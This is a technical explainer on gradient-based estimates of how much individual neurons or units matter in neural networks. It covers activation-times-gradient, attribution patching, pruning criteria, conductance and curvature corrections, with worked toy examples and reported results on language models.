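as $\gamma$ approaches 1. They then assumed that the ratio is about the same at $\gamma = 0$, where the denominator is −1. This gives the first-order estimate:

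$$L(0) - L(1) \approx -\frac{\partial L}{\partial g}\bigg|_{g=1}.$$

The code doesn't need an actual gate. The rest of the network receives the product $gh$, where $h$ is the unit's activation, and this product changes by $h$ for each unit of change in $g$. By the chain rule, the slope in the gate at $g = 1$ is therefore $h$ times the slope in the activation, and the estimate becomes

$$-\,h\,\frac{\partial L}{\partial h}.$$

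The forward pass computes $h$ and the backward pass computes $\partial L/\partial h$ for every unit in the network. A feature map has one activation at each position in the image, and a language model's neuron has one at each position in the text. A single gate multiplies all of a unit's activations, so the estimate for the whole unit is the sum of $h \, \partial L/\partial h$ over positions.

The same reasoning applies to replacement values other than zero. Replacing the unit's activation $h$ with $a$ changes the loss by an estimated $(a - h)\,\partial L/\partial h$. Setting $a$ to the unit's mean activation estimates the effect of mean ablation.

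### When the straight line fits and when it doesn't

If the loss is linear in the gate, the estimate is exact. With $L = 2 - 1.5g$, the slope is −1.5, so the estimate is 1.5, and removing the unit raises the loss by that amount, from 0.5 to 2. Real losses are rarely linear, but some other scores are close to linear. If we score the three-unit network by its output instead of its squared error, the gradient predicts the effect of every removal exactly, because the output is a weighted sum of the activations.

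Now take a classifier that chooses between two options, and suppose that on some input one unit supplies the entire logit difference of 6 in favour of the right answer. With the unit's gate at $g$, the loss is

$$L = \log(1 + e^{-6g}).$$

| Gate | Actual loss | Loss on the straight line |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.002 | 0.002 |
| 0.75 | 0.011 | 0.006 |
| 0.5 | 0.049 | 0.010 |
| 0.25 | 0.201 | 0.014 |
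| 0 | 0.693 | 0.017 |

The slope at $g = 1$ is −0.015, so the estimated importance is 0.015. The true value is 0.691, about 47 times larger. The intact network gives the right answer a probability of 0.9975. Weakening the unit a little hardly changes that probability, but removing the unit reduces it to chance level. The curve is almost flat at $g = 1$, where the gradient is taken, and steep at lower values of $g$, an effect called saturation.

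Saturation can also put units in the wrong order. Suppose another unit, on a harder input, supplies a logit difference of only 1. Its true importance is 0.380 and its estimate is 0.269. That estimate is 18 times the first unit's, although removing the first unit does nearly twice as much damage. In general, with two options, a unit that contributes $c$ to the logit difference gets an estimate of $c(1 - p)$, where $p$ is the intact network's probability for the right answer. The estimates therefore depend mostly on examples where $p is low. Using the logit difference itself as the score avoids this and makes the estimates for these two units exact, at 6 and 1.

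Mozer and Smolensky ran into a similar problem with squared error. If the output misses its target by $e$ and a unit contributes $c$ to the output, removing the unit changes the squared error by $(e - c)^2 - e^2 = c^2 - 2ce$. The gradient gives only the $-2ce$ term, which approaches zero as the network learns the task. In one of their tasks, the output had to be on when two particular inputs were both on (the rule) or when all four inputs were off (the exception). One hidden unit learned the rule and another learned the exception. They credited the rule unit with fifteen of the sixteen cases, but its estimated importance under squared error was 0.029, compared with 0.033 for the exception unit. The network had learned the exception last and still made its largest error on it, so that one case dominated the estimates.

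Mozer and Smolensky corrected the ranking by training on squared error but scoring units with absolute error, whose slope doesn't shrink as the output approaches its target. The rule unit then scored 1.49 and the exception unit 0.17. The estimates could still be far from the measured relevance. In their cue salience task, the one input that mattered had an estimated relevance of 0.46 and a measured relevance of 5.36, presumably because the output unit's S-shaped activation function was nearly flat by the end of training. The derivative also fluctuated strongly over time, so they smoothed it with a running average that gave the newest value a weight of 0.2 and the previous average a weight of 0.8.

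The straight-line estimate can also be too high. Suppose the next layer passes on only the part of a unit's activation above 1, and the activation is 1.01. The unit adds 0.01 to the output, but the gradient there is 1, so activation times gradient gives 1.01. *How Important Is a Neuron?* (2018) describes this kind of error and also reports scores with the wrong sign in a real sentiment analysis network.

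For two duplicate units with $L = (1 - g_1)(1 - g_2)$, both slopes are zero at the intact network, so the gradient scores both copies at zero, as leave-one-out does. The gradient can also miss units that leave-one-out would detect. *Learning Important Features Through Propagating Activation Differences* (2017) describes a small network that outputs the smaller of two numbers. If these are 2 and 3, the output is 2, and setting either number to zero reduces the output to 0. But a slight change to the 3 has no effect, so the gradient is nonzero only for the 2.

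### Leaving out the activation

Some researchers use the plain gradient, $\partial L/\partial h$ or the slope of a class's score, without multiplying by the activation. This measures how much the result would change if the unit were slightly more active, rather than if it were removed. In the three-unit network with input (1, 2), the gradients with respect to the activations are −1, −0.5 and −2, so the plain gradient ranks unit 3 first, although that unit is off and removing it changes nothing. Multiplying by the activations, which are 2, 1 and 0, ranks unit 3 last.

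The plain gradient also depends on an arbitrary choice of scale. If we double a ReLU unit's incoming weights and bias and halve its outgoing weights, the network still computes the same function. The plain gradient halves, but activation times gradient stays the same. The plain gradient can also have the wrong sign where activations can be negative. *Feature Perturbation Augmentation for Reliable Evaluation of Importance Estimators in Neural Networks* (2023) makes this point about input pixels.

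The gradient alone can still be useful. In *Prediction Gradients for Feature Extraction and Analysis from Convolutional Neural Networks*, Lo, Cohen and Ding trained a network with 23 feature maps to recognise fifteen people's faces. For each of five people, they averaged the gradient of that person's output over that person's photographs and ranked the feature maps by its size. Zeroing the ten maps with the largest gradients brought the error rate close to 100%, while zeroing the ten with the smallest left it below 25%. The network's activation function kept every activation between −1 and 1, which may be why ignoring the activations did little harm.

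In *Choose Your Neuron*, Selvaraju, Chattopadhyay and colleagues (2018) wanted to find which neurons go with which kind of animal, to build classifiers for animals the network had never seen. They scored each neuron by averaging the gradient of a class's score over the positions in its feature map. Across 10,000 images, the rank correlation between two images' neuron scores averaged 0.817 when the images showed the same class and 0.076 when they showed different classes. One reason they suggest is that a ReLU network is linear as long as the same units stay active, so similar images often have nearly the same gradient. The plain gradient is therefore a stable description of a class, but this stability is not evidence that removing the top-ranked neurons would do the most harm.

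Recent work on language models often includes the activation in the score. *Neuron-Level Analysis of Cultural Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) multiplies each neuron's activation by the gradient of the answer's probability, and derives the product as a first-order estimate of the effect of setting the neuron to zero. The formula has no minus sign because a higher probability is better. The paper then keeps each neuron's highest score at any position in the text. This finds neurons that matter a great deal at a single word, but estimating the effect of removing a neuron throughout the text would require adding up its scores at all positions.

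### Attribution patching

The gradient can also estimate the effect of activation patching, which swaps in the activation from a contrasting input. If $M$ is the score, $h$ the activation on the input being processed and $h'$ the activation on the contrasting input, then

$$M(h') - M(h) \approx (h' - h)\,\frac{\partial M}{\partial h}.$$

Nanda's *Attribution Patching* introduced the technique under that name for language models. For a component that outputs many numbers, such as an attention head, the method multiplies each number's change by its gradient and adds up the results. *Correcting Attribution Patching with a Few Exact Measurements* (2026) describes the method using a dial $t$, much like the gate. The dial leaves the activation unchanged at $t = 0$ and replaces it fully at $t = 1$, and attribution patching computes the slope at $t = 0$.

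The method needs a forward pass on each of the two inputs and one backward pass, which together take about as much computation as four forward passes. GPT-2 XL has 48 layers with 25 attention heads each, so patching each head separately at every position of a 100-token prompt would take 120,000 forward passes. Nanda estimates the speed-up at about 30,000 times. Models have even more neurons than heads. Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues (2024), in *AtP*, counted 2.7 billion combinations of neuron and position for a single 1,024-token prompt in Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter model.

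In the three-unit network, patching can give different results from removal. Suppose the input is (1, 2), with a target of 3, and the contrasting input is (2, 1). Unit 1 has an activation of 2 on both inputs, so patching it has no effect and its attribution score is 0, even though removing it raises the loss by 6. Patching unit 2 changes its activation from 1 to 4. Its gradient is −0.5, so the estimated effect is a 1.5 decrease in the loss. The loss actually rises by 0.75, because the output goes from 2.5 to 4, past the target. Raising the output slightly would have lowered the loss, as the gradient indicates. If the method were used to estimate the change in the output instead of the loss, the estimate would be exactly right.

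The estimate should therefore work best when the patch is small. Nanda compared it with real patching on GPT-2 small's name-copying task and found that it worked well for the outputs of attention heads and most layers, but poorly for the whole residual stream and the first MLP layer. LayerNorm probably contributes to the poor estimates, because it makes the effect of a change depend on its size relative to the rest of the stream. *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery* (2023) found that the estimates for connections between components in another task were about twice as large as the measured effects.

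Nanda recommends the method for shortlisting components, and Kramár and colleagues use it that way, then patch the components in order of estimated effect to measure their actual effects. Patching reveals which components were overestimated. But a component with a large effect and an estimate near zero stays at the bottom of the list, so the experimenter may never patch it.

### What happens when scores are averaged

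Like measured importance, these estimates can be averaged over a data set with or without their signs. A third option is to average their squares. Here are three imaginary units, with their estimated importance on four examples:

| Unit | Scores on four examples | Signed average | Absolute average | Average square |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.3, 0.3, 0.3, 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.09 |
| B | 0.5, −0.5, 0.5, −0.5 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.25 |
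| C | 0.8, 0, 0, 0 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.16 |

The signed average ranks the units A, C, B. The absolute average ranks them B, A, C. The average square ranks them B, C, A, because squaring gives extra weight to C's one large effect. Only the signed average shows whether a unit helps on balance.

For attribution patching, Kramár and colleagues define a component's contribution as the absolute value of its average effect, which lets opposite effects cancel. They estimate it by averaging the absolute values of the individual estimates, because positive and negative estimates might otherwise cancel by mistake and hide an important component. As a result, a component like B, whose true contribution is 0 by their definition, can score highly.

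Ignoring the sign can be the right choice for pruning. Molchanov, Tyree and colleagues (2016), in *Pruning Convolutional Neural Networks for Resource Efficient Inference*, removed each of 4,224 feature maps in turn from VGG-16, an image classifier that they had adapted to recognise 200 species of bird. They then deleted maps in two orders, without retraining. Starting with the maps whose removal changed the average loss least, in either direction, preserved more accuracy than starting with those whose removal lowered it most. A removal that lowers the loss a lot is still a large change to the network, and they concluded that such changes accumulate and make it unstable. Persand, Anderson and Gregg (2019), in *A Taxonomy of Channel Pruning Signals in CNNs*, explain that absolute and squared scores select the removals that change the loss least, rather than those that leave it lowest.

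### Why the average slope vanishes

The signed average has a further problem, which comes from training itself. Multiplying a ReLU unit's incoming weights and its bias by $g$ multiplies its output by $g$, so this has the same effect as a gate. The slope in the gate must then equal

$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial g} = \sum_s w_s\,\frac{\partial L}{\partial w_s},$$

where the sum runs over the unit's incoming weights and its bias. For unit 1 of the three-unit network, the weights are 1 and 1, the bias is −1, and their slopes on the input (1, 2) are −1, −2 and −1. The sum is −1 − 2 + 1 = −2, the same as the slope in the gate.

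Training adjusts every weight until the average slope of the loss in that weight is close to zero. If the average slopes reach zero, the average of the sum is also zero, and so is every unit's signed score on the training data. In practice, training usually stops earlier, and the slopes need not average to zero on new data. Many training runs also penalize large weights. With a penalty of $\frac{\lambda}{2}\sum_s w_s^2$, training settles where the average slope in each weight is $-\lambda w_s$, so the unit's signed score is $\lambda \sum_s w_s^2$, which only measures how large its weights are.

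The gradient can average to zero across the training examples without being zero on each one. Suppose a unit always outputs 1 and feeds a linear output with a weight of 2, and two training examples have targets of 1 and 3. The prediction of 2 minimizes the average squared error. If we multiply the unit's output by $g$, the squared errors are $(2g - 1)^2$ and $(2g - 3)^2$, with slopes of 4 and −4 at $g = 1$. The signed score is therefore 0, while the absolute score is 4. Removing the unit raises the average loss from 1 to 5, so its true importance is also 4.

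That match is a coincidence, though. If the targets are 1.9 and 2.1 instead, the slopes become 0.4 and −0.4 and the absolute score falls to 0.4, but removing the unit still raises the average loss by 4. The absolute score reflects how much the slopes differ across examples. It can be very low for a unit the network relies on, if the network fits those examples almost perfectly.

Le Cun and colleagues treated the average slope as zero and used the curvature of the loss instead. In 2016 Molchanov and colleagues argued that the slope is still informative if you take absolute values before averaging over examples. If a unit's slopes follow a bell curve centred on zero, their average absolute value is about 0.8 times their standard deviation, so this average measures how widely the slopes vary. For each image, Molchanov and colleagues averaged activation times gradient over the positions in a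 feature map and took the absolute value, then averaged the results over images.

Averaging over positions instead of summing doesn't change the ranking within a layer, where all the maps are the same size, but it does change the ranking between layers. On a standard input, VGG-16's first maps have 50,176 positions and its last ones have 196, so the averages are not on a common scale. This may be one reason Molchanov and colleagues had to rescale the scores layer by layer before comparing them across the network.

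### The squared Taylor criterion

Three years later, Molchanov, Mallya and colleagues (2019), in *Importance Estimation for Neural Network Pruning*, defined importance as the squared change in loss. Their first-order estimate, which takes its name from the Taylor expansion behind it, is the square of the slope in the gate:

$$\left(\frac{\partial L}{\partial g}\right)^2 = \left(\sum_s w_s\,\frac{\partial L}{\partial w_s}\right)^2.$$

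Ordinary training already computes everything on the right-hand side, so scoring the units doesn't require storing their activations. Another version squares each weight's term before summing, so that terms within the same unit cannot cancel.

The batch size affects what the squared score measures. Software normally averages the gradient over a batch of examples, and squaring comes afterwards. If a unit's slope has mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$ across independent examples, the expected score from batches of $B$ examples is

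$$\mu^2 + \frac{\sigma^2}{B}.$$

If the mean is 0.01 and the standard deviation is 0.5, the score with one example at a time is 0.2501, almost all of it from the spread. With batches of 256, which Molchanov and colleagues used for ImageNet, the score is about 0.0011, and the spread still accounts for about nine tenths of it. The mean would dominate only with batches of well over 2,500, and the score would then estimate the square of the unit's net effect.

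However, the spread does contain some information. Molchanov and colleagues relate the squared score to the Fisher information, which measures how sensitive a model's probabilities are to a parameter. When the loss is the negative logarithm of the right answer's probability and the network's probabilities match the true frequencies, the Fisher information equals the average curvature of the loss. The squared slopes then contain much the same information as the curvature that Le Cun and colleagues used.

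Molchanov and colleagues pruned a network while training it at a low learning rate. They collected scores over 30 batches, removed the 100 lowest-scoring units, and then started collecting again. Removing 30% of the parameters of ResNet-101 this way raised its ImageNet error only from 22.63% to 22.65%, partly because the network kept training. Updating the scores also helped. Removing 10,000 units in a single step and then retraining gave an error of 25.3%, compared with 24.6% for a network pruned gradually to a comparable size.

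The accuracy of the estimate depends heavily on where the gate is placed. Many image networks contain batch normalisation, which rescales each feature map to a standard spread, using the average and spread of the current batch during training. In a small ResNet, moving the gates from just after this step to just before it cut the rank correlation between estimated and measured importance from 0.955 to 0.275 for the layers affected. This is likely because normalisation cancels the gate. If a gate halves a feature map, normalisation scales it back up and the loss stays the same. The slope at $g = 1$ is therefore close to zero for every unit, however important it is. The loss jumps only at $g = 0$, when there is nothing left to scale up.

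## Finding and correcting errors in the gradient estimate

Taking the gradient with respect to a neuron's output, instead of the weighted sum that enters its activation function, can make a gradient estimate more accurate without extra computation. Activation patching gives the same answer whichever of the two it replaces, but attribution patching does not. Zhang and Wang (2026), in *When Attribution Patching Lies*, found a median error of 35.2% with the sum and 4.3% with the output in Pythia-410M. In Pythia-2.8B the errors were 35.4% and 6.2%. A gradient taken at the sum treats the activation function as a straight line, whereas a gradient taken at the output uses the function's exact result. Kramár and colleagues use the output for this reason.

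The choice of score also affects the error. For neurons in the last layer of Pythia-410M, with the gradient taken at the sum, Zhang and Wang got an error of 40.9% when they scored the model by the log-probability of the right word, and 33.3% when they used that word's raw logit.

Other methods keep the single backward pass but change how it works. Relevance patching (RelP, 2025) replaces the gradients with propagation coefficients, and Zhang and Wang credit it with producing more faithful circuits. GIM changes the backward pass through the softmax, the step that turns attention scores into proportions. When Zhang and Wang used GIM to score single attention heads, it was significantly less accurate than the ordinary gradient on 12 of 13 tasks. Its developers designed it to score the connections between components instead.

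### Averaging the slope between on and off

A well-placed gradient can still fail if the score levels off. In the earlier saturation example, one unit supplied a logit difference of 6, and the slope at the intact network made its importance look about 47 times too small. The slope is much steeper at lower values of the gate, so the obvious repair is to average it over the whole range. By the fundamental theorem of calculus,

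$$L(0) - L(1) = -\int_0^1 \frac{\partial L}{\partial g}\,dg,$$

which holds however curved the loss is. A computer approximates the integral by taking the slope at a few evenly spaced points. Here are the midpoints of five equal intervals:

| Gate | Slope of the loss, sign reversed |
|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.027 |
| 0.7 | 0.089 |
| 0.5 | 0.285 |
| 0.3 | 0.851 |
| 0.1 | 2.126 |
| Average | 0.675 |

The true importance is 0.691. Ten midpoints would give 0.687.

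However, each slope takes a forward and a backward pass, or about as much computing as three forward passes, so five slopes take as much as fifteen forward passes. Removing the unit takes only one forward pass and gives the exact answer. *Correcting Attribution Patching with a Few Exact Measurements* reports measured times for Gemma-2-9B. Averaging four slopes for each of 256 neurons took about 73 seconds per layer, while patching all 14,336 neurons in the layer exactly took 125 seconds on one task, 53 on another and 69 on a third.

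Averaging saves computing only if all the units change together, so that each pass serves every one of them. Integrated gradients, a method for scoring the inputs of a network, works this way. It starts from a neutral baseline, such as a black image, and turns it gradually into the real input. At each step it multiplies every pixel's gradient by the change in that pixel, and then it adds up the results. *How Important Is a Neuron?* extends the idea to hidden units and calls the result conductance. If $F$ is the network's score, $x'$ the baseline, $x$ the input and $\alpha$ the fraction of the way between them, the conductance of a unit with activation $h$ is

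$$\text{Cond}_h = \sum_i (x_i - x_i')\int_0^1 \frac{\partial F}{\partial h}\,\frac{\partial h}{\partial x_i}\,d\alpha.$$

The sum runs over every input, which made the original version so slow that its developers tested it on only 100 images. Shrikumar, Su and Kundaje (2018), in *Computationally Efficient Measures of Internal Neuron Importance*, noticed that the chain rule collapses the sum. All that matters is how the unit's own activation changes along the way:

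$$\text{Cond}_h = \int_0^1 \frac{\partial F}{\partial h}\,\frac{dh}{d\alpha}\,d\alpha \approx \sum_{k=1}^{n} \frac{\partial F}{\partial h}\bigg|_{k}\,(h_k - h_{k-1}).$$

In practice, the method runs the network on $n$ inputs between the baseline and the real input, and at each step multiplies the unit's gradient by the change in its activation since the previous step. This takes $n$ forward and $n$ backward passes in total to cover all the units.

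Conductance handles saturation well. *How Important Is a Neuron?* gives the example of a unit that outputs twice its input, followed by a layer that caps the value at 1. When the input is 1, the unit outputs 2, which is above the cap, so the gradient of the final output with respect to the unit is zero. But as the input goes from 0 to 1, the final output rises with the unit until it reaches the cap, so the unit's conductance is 1, the full change in the output.

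The conductances of a layer's units add up to the score on the input minus the score on the baseline, which makes conductance a different quantity from leave-one-out importance. In the three-unit network, if the baseline is (0, 0) and the input is (1, 2), the output is 2.5 for both. From baseline to input, unit 1 rises from 0 to 2, unit 2 stays at 1 and unit 3 falls from 1 to 0. Their outgoing weights are 1, 0.5 and 2, so their conductances are 2, 0 and −2, which add up to zero. Switching the units off one at a time on the input (1, 2) would lower the output by 2, 0.5 and 0, so the two methods agree only on unit 1.

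The experiments reflect this difference. In an image classifier, conductance had a correlation of 0.79 with the measured effect of removing each filter, while activation times gradient had a correlation of 0.92. In a sentiment classifier, the correlations were 0.88 and 0.99. *How Important Is a Neuron?* attributes the gap partly to the test, since removing one filter at a time is much like taking a gradient. But leave-one-out importance is defined as the effect of removing one unit at a time, so activation times gradient was the better estimate of it in these experiments, and it also takes less computation.

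Conductance was better than activation times gradient at finding filters that identify a class. The researchers picked the highest-scoring filters for each of five classes and trained a simple classifier on only those filters. With five filters, its accuracy over four such tasks was 68.9% using conductance and 56.9% using activation times gradient. With twenty, it was 87.8% using conductance and 84.4% using activation times gradient. Removing filters in order of conductance changed the network's answer after 3.7 removals on average, out of 5,484 filters.

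Shrikumar and colleagues tested a digit classifier by resetting the tenth of neurons whose activations differed most from the baseline, then comparing the change in the score with the sum of the neurons' estimates. In the second convolutional layer, conductance with 100 steps had an average error of 255.7 and took 1,083 seconds. A single gradient multiplied by the change in activation had an error of 255.3 and took 14 seconds. The researchers had used the score before the softmax to avoid saturation, and they warn that the two methods' errors may not be so similar elsewhere. DeepLIFT, a method with special rules for passing credit back through each non-linear step, lowered the error to 145.7 in 15 seconds, but it can give different scores to two networks that compute the same function.

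### Adding a term for curvature

Instead of sampling the slope at several points, one can measure how fast it is changing at the intact network. Let $a$ be a component's activation, $\delta$ the change that patching makes to it, and $M$ the score. Zhang and Wang split the true effect into three parts:

$$M(a + \delta) - M(a) = \nabla M \cdot \delta + \tfrac{1}{2}\,\delta^{\top} H \delta + \Phi.$$

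$\nabla M \cdot \delta$ is the attribution patching estimate. $H$ is the Hessian, a table of second derivatives with an entry for each pair of numbers in the activation. For a neuron at one position in the text, the curvature term $\tfrac{1}{2}\delta^{\top}H\delta$ is half the second derivative times $\delta^2$. $\Phi$ is the remainder, which shrinks with the cube of the patch's size if the curvature changes smoothly.

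The reliability score compares the size of the curvature term with that of the estimate:

$$\tilde{R} = \frac{|\delta^{\top} H \delta|}{2\,|\nabla M \cdot \delta|}.$$

A score far below 1 suggests that the straight line fits well, while a score near 1 means that the omitted curvature could be as large as the estimate. The correction then adds the curvature term to the estimate.

Both formulas also apply to gates, with $\delta = -1$ for a removal. In the saturation example, the first-order estimate is 0.015 and the curvature term is 0.044, so the reliability score is 3. The corrected estimate is 0.059, which is four times larger than the first-order estimate but still only about a twelfth of the true importance. For the other unit in that example, which supplied a logit difference of only 1, the two terms are 0.269 and 0.098, and the reliability score is 0.37. Their sum is 0.367, close to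 the true importance of 0.380. The corrected estimates still put the two units in the wrong order.

The software can compute the Hessian-vector product $H\delta$ without building the whole Hessian. It computes the gradient, multiplies it by $\delta$, and differentiates the result, which takes one additional backward pass. On Pythia-410M, this raised the time per prompt from 0.8 to 2.2 seconds.

Using the curvature of the neuron's own activation function, which has a simple formula, would take even less computation. Zhang and Wang tried this and got errors above 750%, far worse than with no correction. Across three model families, the curvature of the whole network was 2 to 66 times the neuron's own, and the correlation between them was only 0.04. The curvature comes mostly from how the rest of the network responds to the change.

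LayerNorm, an obvious candidate, may not be the main source of error in the gradient estimate. In *Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time*, Baroni, Schaeffer and colleagues (2025) replaced each LayerNorm in GPT-2 with a fixed linear rescaling while fine-tuning the model. They then compared attribution patching with real patching on 480 name-copying prompts. The estimates were no more accurate than in a model given the same fine-tuning but with its LayerNorm kept. They tested only the residual stream of GPT-2 small, so LayerNorm could still matter for single neurons or in other models.

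The reliability score misses few large errors but raises many false alarms. On Pythia-410M, a threshold of 0.3 caught 89% of the components whose estimates were off by more than half, but it flagged 40% of all components, and only 36% of those had errors that large. Zhang and Wang propose correcting only the flagged components. With a threshold of 0.1 on GPT-2's name-copying task, they report 97% of the benefit with 28% of the computation. But the numerator of $\tilde{R}$ is twice the size of the correction, so computing the score already involves computing the correction. The reported saving seems to leave this out. The score is more useful for deciding which components need an exact measurement.

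### Several small corrections instead of one

When the patch is large, a single curvature term can overshoot or fall short. Zhang and Wang's multi-step version divides the patch into $K$ equal parts and recalculates the slope and curvature at the start of each:

$$\sum_{k=1}^{K}\left[\nabla M(a_{k-1})\cdot\frac{\delta}{K} + \frac{1}{2K^2}\,\delta^{\top}H(a_{k-1})\,\delta\right], \qquad a_{k-1} = a + \frac{k-1}{K}\,\delta.$$

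The error bound shrinks as $1/K^2$, but the number of backward passes rises to $2K$. Five steps bring the saturated unit's estimate to 0.631, which is much better than 0.059, but the plain average over five midpoints gave 0.675 with half as many backward passes.

Zhang and Wang compared the methods on attention heads in three kinds of task. The model had to copy the right name, complete a fact, or finish a sentence such as "The war lasted from the year 1732 to the year 17" with a later year. The table gives the average error on the five heads with the largest true effects, as a percentage of the range of true effects.

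| Model and task | Gradient only | One correction | Five steps | Slope averaged at ten points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, names | 18.07 | 12.00 | 2.97 | 3.30 |
| GPT-2, years | 44.06 | 33.80 | 23.33 | 32.98 |
| Pythia-410M, names | 22.34 | 47.48 | 18.03 | 17.26 |
| Pythia-410M, facts | 68.65 | 65.58 | 64.41 | 63.91 |
| Pythia-410M, years | 35.68 | 25.55 | 21.47 | 24.62 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B, names | 14.80 | 5.69 | 2.94 | 3.16 |
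| Qwen2.5-1.5B, facts | 41.57 | 35.79 | 32.06 | 31.95 |
| Gemma-2-2B, names | 16.53 | 9.07 | 6.58 | 6.63 |
| Gemma-2-2B, facts | 51.71 | 43.16 | 40.66 | 40.57 |
| Gemma-2-2B, years | 7.41 | 0.62 | – | – |
| Llama-3.1-8B, names | 19.78 | 8.42 | 3.54 | – |
| Llama-3.1-8B, facts | 53.19 | 50.50 | 48.69 | – |
| Llama-3.1-8B, years | 19.51 | 7.75 | 6.51 | – |
| Gemma-2-9B, facts | 60.82 | 56.97 | 56.93 | – |

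The best result on a large model was for Llama-3.1-8B on the name task, where correction reduced the error by 82%, from 19.78 to 3.54. For Pythia-410M on the same task, a single correction overshot and more than doubled the error, but taking several steps fixed this. Five-step correction and ten-point averaging use the same number of backward passes. Zhang and Wang ran both on nine tasks. The two methods were statistically tied on seven, and five-step correction was more accurate on the other two.

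A correction can change which components are included in a circuit. One attention head in GPT-2 that detects repeated names has a true effect of 0.765 on the name task, the seventh largest. Its gradient estimate was 0.174, which ranked it 27th. The correction raised the estimate to 0.404 and the rank to 12th. Corrections also helped when Zhang and Wang set activations to zero instead of patching them, reducing the median error of the estimates on GPT-2's name task from 13.2% to 2.2%.

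The error on the factual tasks is harder to explain. Averaging the slope as one head's activation changes should converge on that head's exact effect as the number of points grows. Yet the error on Pythia-410M's facts was still 64% with ten points. On its name task, the error was slightly higher with 35 points, at 18.47, than with ten. Curvature between the two activations is therefore unlikely to explain most of the remaining error.

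Zhang and Wang judged ten-point averaging infeasible for models of 8 billion parameters or more because it would take about 25 GPU-days per task. Exact patching needs one forward pass per head, which would take roughly a thirtieth as long, or about 20 GPU-hours. By comparison, their own single correction took between 2.4 and 28.7 GPU-hours.

They also describe a batched version that handles all components in the same two backward passes. This takes much less computation, but a Hessian-vector product that combines every component's change also includes the interactions between them. For the two duplicate units with $L = (1 - g_1)(1 - g_2)$, the batched version gives each unit a score of 0.5 instead of its leave-one-out importance of 0. These scores add up to the damage from removing both units, which may be useful to know, but they no longer estimate the effect of removing just one.

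### Dropping one layer at a time from the backward pass

Some neurons get an estimate near zero because two large effects almost cancel. Suppose a neuron raises the score by 1.00 directly and lowers it by 0.90 through its effect on a later layer, so its true total effect is 0.10. If the gradient overestimates the second effect by 10%, that effect becomes −0.99 and the estimated total is 0.01, which is ten times too small. This problem is plausible because self-repair and counterweights produce this kind of opposition.

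AtP\*, the improved version of attribution patching that Kramár and colleagues developed, includes a step called GradDrop for such cases. They describe it as dropout on the backward pass, although it works through the layers in order and nothing about it is random. For each of the model's $L$ layers in turn, GradDrop sets the gradient through that layer to zero and estimates every neuron's effect again. It then combines the absolute values:

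$$\hat{c} = \frac{1}{L-1}\sum_{\ell=1}^{L}\big|\hat{I}_\ell\big|,$$

where $\hat{I}_\ell$ is the estimate with layer $\ell$ dropped. The divisor is $L - 1$ because dropping the neuron's own layer always gives zero.

If the neuron above is in a model with ten layers, dropping its own layer gives an estimate of 0. Dropping the layer that reacts to it removes the −0.99 and leaves 1.00. Each of the other eight estimates is still 0.01. The total is 1.08, and dividing by 9 gives 0.12, which is enough to move the neuron up the list. This is close to the true 0.10 only by luck, since the same calculation with 36 layers would give 0.04. A neuron that does nothing stays at zero whichever layer is dropped, because it has no large effects to uncover. A neuron whose effects really do cancel will also move up the list, but measuring it exactly then reveals the mistake.

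The calculation adds $L$ backward passes, or about half as many if the software reuses intermediate results. Kramár and colleagues tried it on the neurons of Pythia-12B with a prompt that named Barcelona and asked for its country, using Beijing as the contrast. The calculation greatly improved the ranks of the most important neurons that the plain gradient had missed. For two of the three worst cases, the direct effect was 5.35 and 12.2 times as large as the total effect, as one would expect from cancellation. The third had no direct effect, so any cancellation must have been between indirect routes.

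Only a small minority of neurons needed this correction, and it helps less when the experimenter averages over many prompts, because a neuron whose effects cancel on one prompt often has a clear effect on another. AtP\* also corrects a separate error in attention, where the gradient underestimates the effect of changing a head's query if the softmax is saturated. It recalculates the attention weights exactly and uses gradients only for the rest of the network, which takes less compute than two forward passes.

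AtP\* can still miss important neurons. To check for this, Kramár and colleagues set aside the neurons it ranks highest and patch random groups of the rest. They then compare the groups that contain a given neuron with those that don't, which gives an upper limit, at a chosen level of confidence, on the largest effect they could have missed.

### Measuring a few neurons and correcting the rest

*Correcting Attribution Patching with a Few Exact Measurements*, from October 2026, introduces a method called Guided-AP, which learns about the errors from real measurements. It relies on the finding that, on a single prompt, many neurons' estimates tend to be off in the same direction. For each layer, the procedure is:

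1. Estimate every neuron's effect with attribution patching.
2. Rank the neurons by the size of the estimate and divide the ranking into eight equal groups.
3. Pick eight neurons at random from each group, patch these 64 exactly, and record how far off each estimate was.
4. Add the median of the 64 errors to the estimate of every neuron that remains unmeasured.
5. Patch the 192 neurons with the largest remaining estimates exactly and use the results directly.

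The median works better than the mean because a few neurons have very large errors. On the name task, using the mean instead cut the improvement from 17% to 5%. The 64 neurons also have to represent the whole layer. Calculating the median from the neurons with the largest estimates instead raised the error in eight of nine settings and nearly doubled it on the name task, because the errors on the largest estimates are a poor guide to the errors on thousands of small ones.

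The baseline for Guided-AP uses the same running time to check the largest estimates exactly and leaves the rest unchanged. On Gemma-2-9B, Guided-AP's average error was lower than the baseline's by 17% on names, 26% on facts and 20% on subject-verb agreement, and it did better on at least 96 of the 100 prompts in each task. The improvement was 11% to 24% on Qwen3-14B and 14% to 18% on Qwen3-32B, where 256 neurons are only 1% of a layer.

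Part of the shared error may come from rounding. Every measured effect is a difference from the intact network's score, so a rounding error in that score shifts all the measurements equally. When the researchers calculated the reference scores with a more precise final step, the gain on Gemma-2-9B fell to between 10% and 23%. On Qwen3-32B's factual task, it fell from 17.5% to 8.2%. Most of the gain on Gemma remained, but the "exact" measurement has its own error for neurons with tiny effects.

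Adding the same number to every unmeasured estimate keeps them in the same order, although the order can change if they are ranked by absolute value. Both Guided-AP and simple checking found nearly all of the ten most important neurons. Guided-AP therefore helps mainly when the sizes of the effects matter, for instance when they are added up over a layer.

A second version of the method learns from earlier prompts. The researchers tested it on attention heads, using 1,600 exact measurements on 50 prompts to learn each head's typical error. They then corrected the heads' estimated average effects on 100 new prompts without making any measurements on them. For factual completion, this reduced the error by 75% in Qwen3-8B and 79% in Qwen2.5-7B, but on the name task it raised Qwen2.5-7B's error by 52%.

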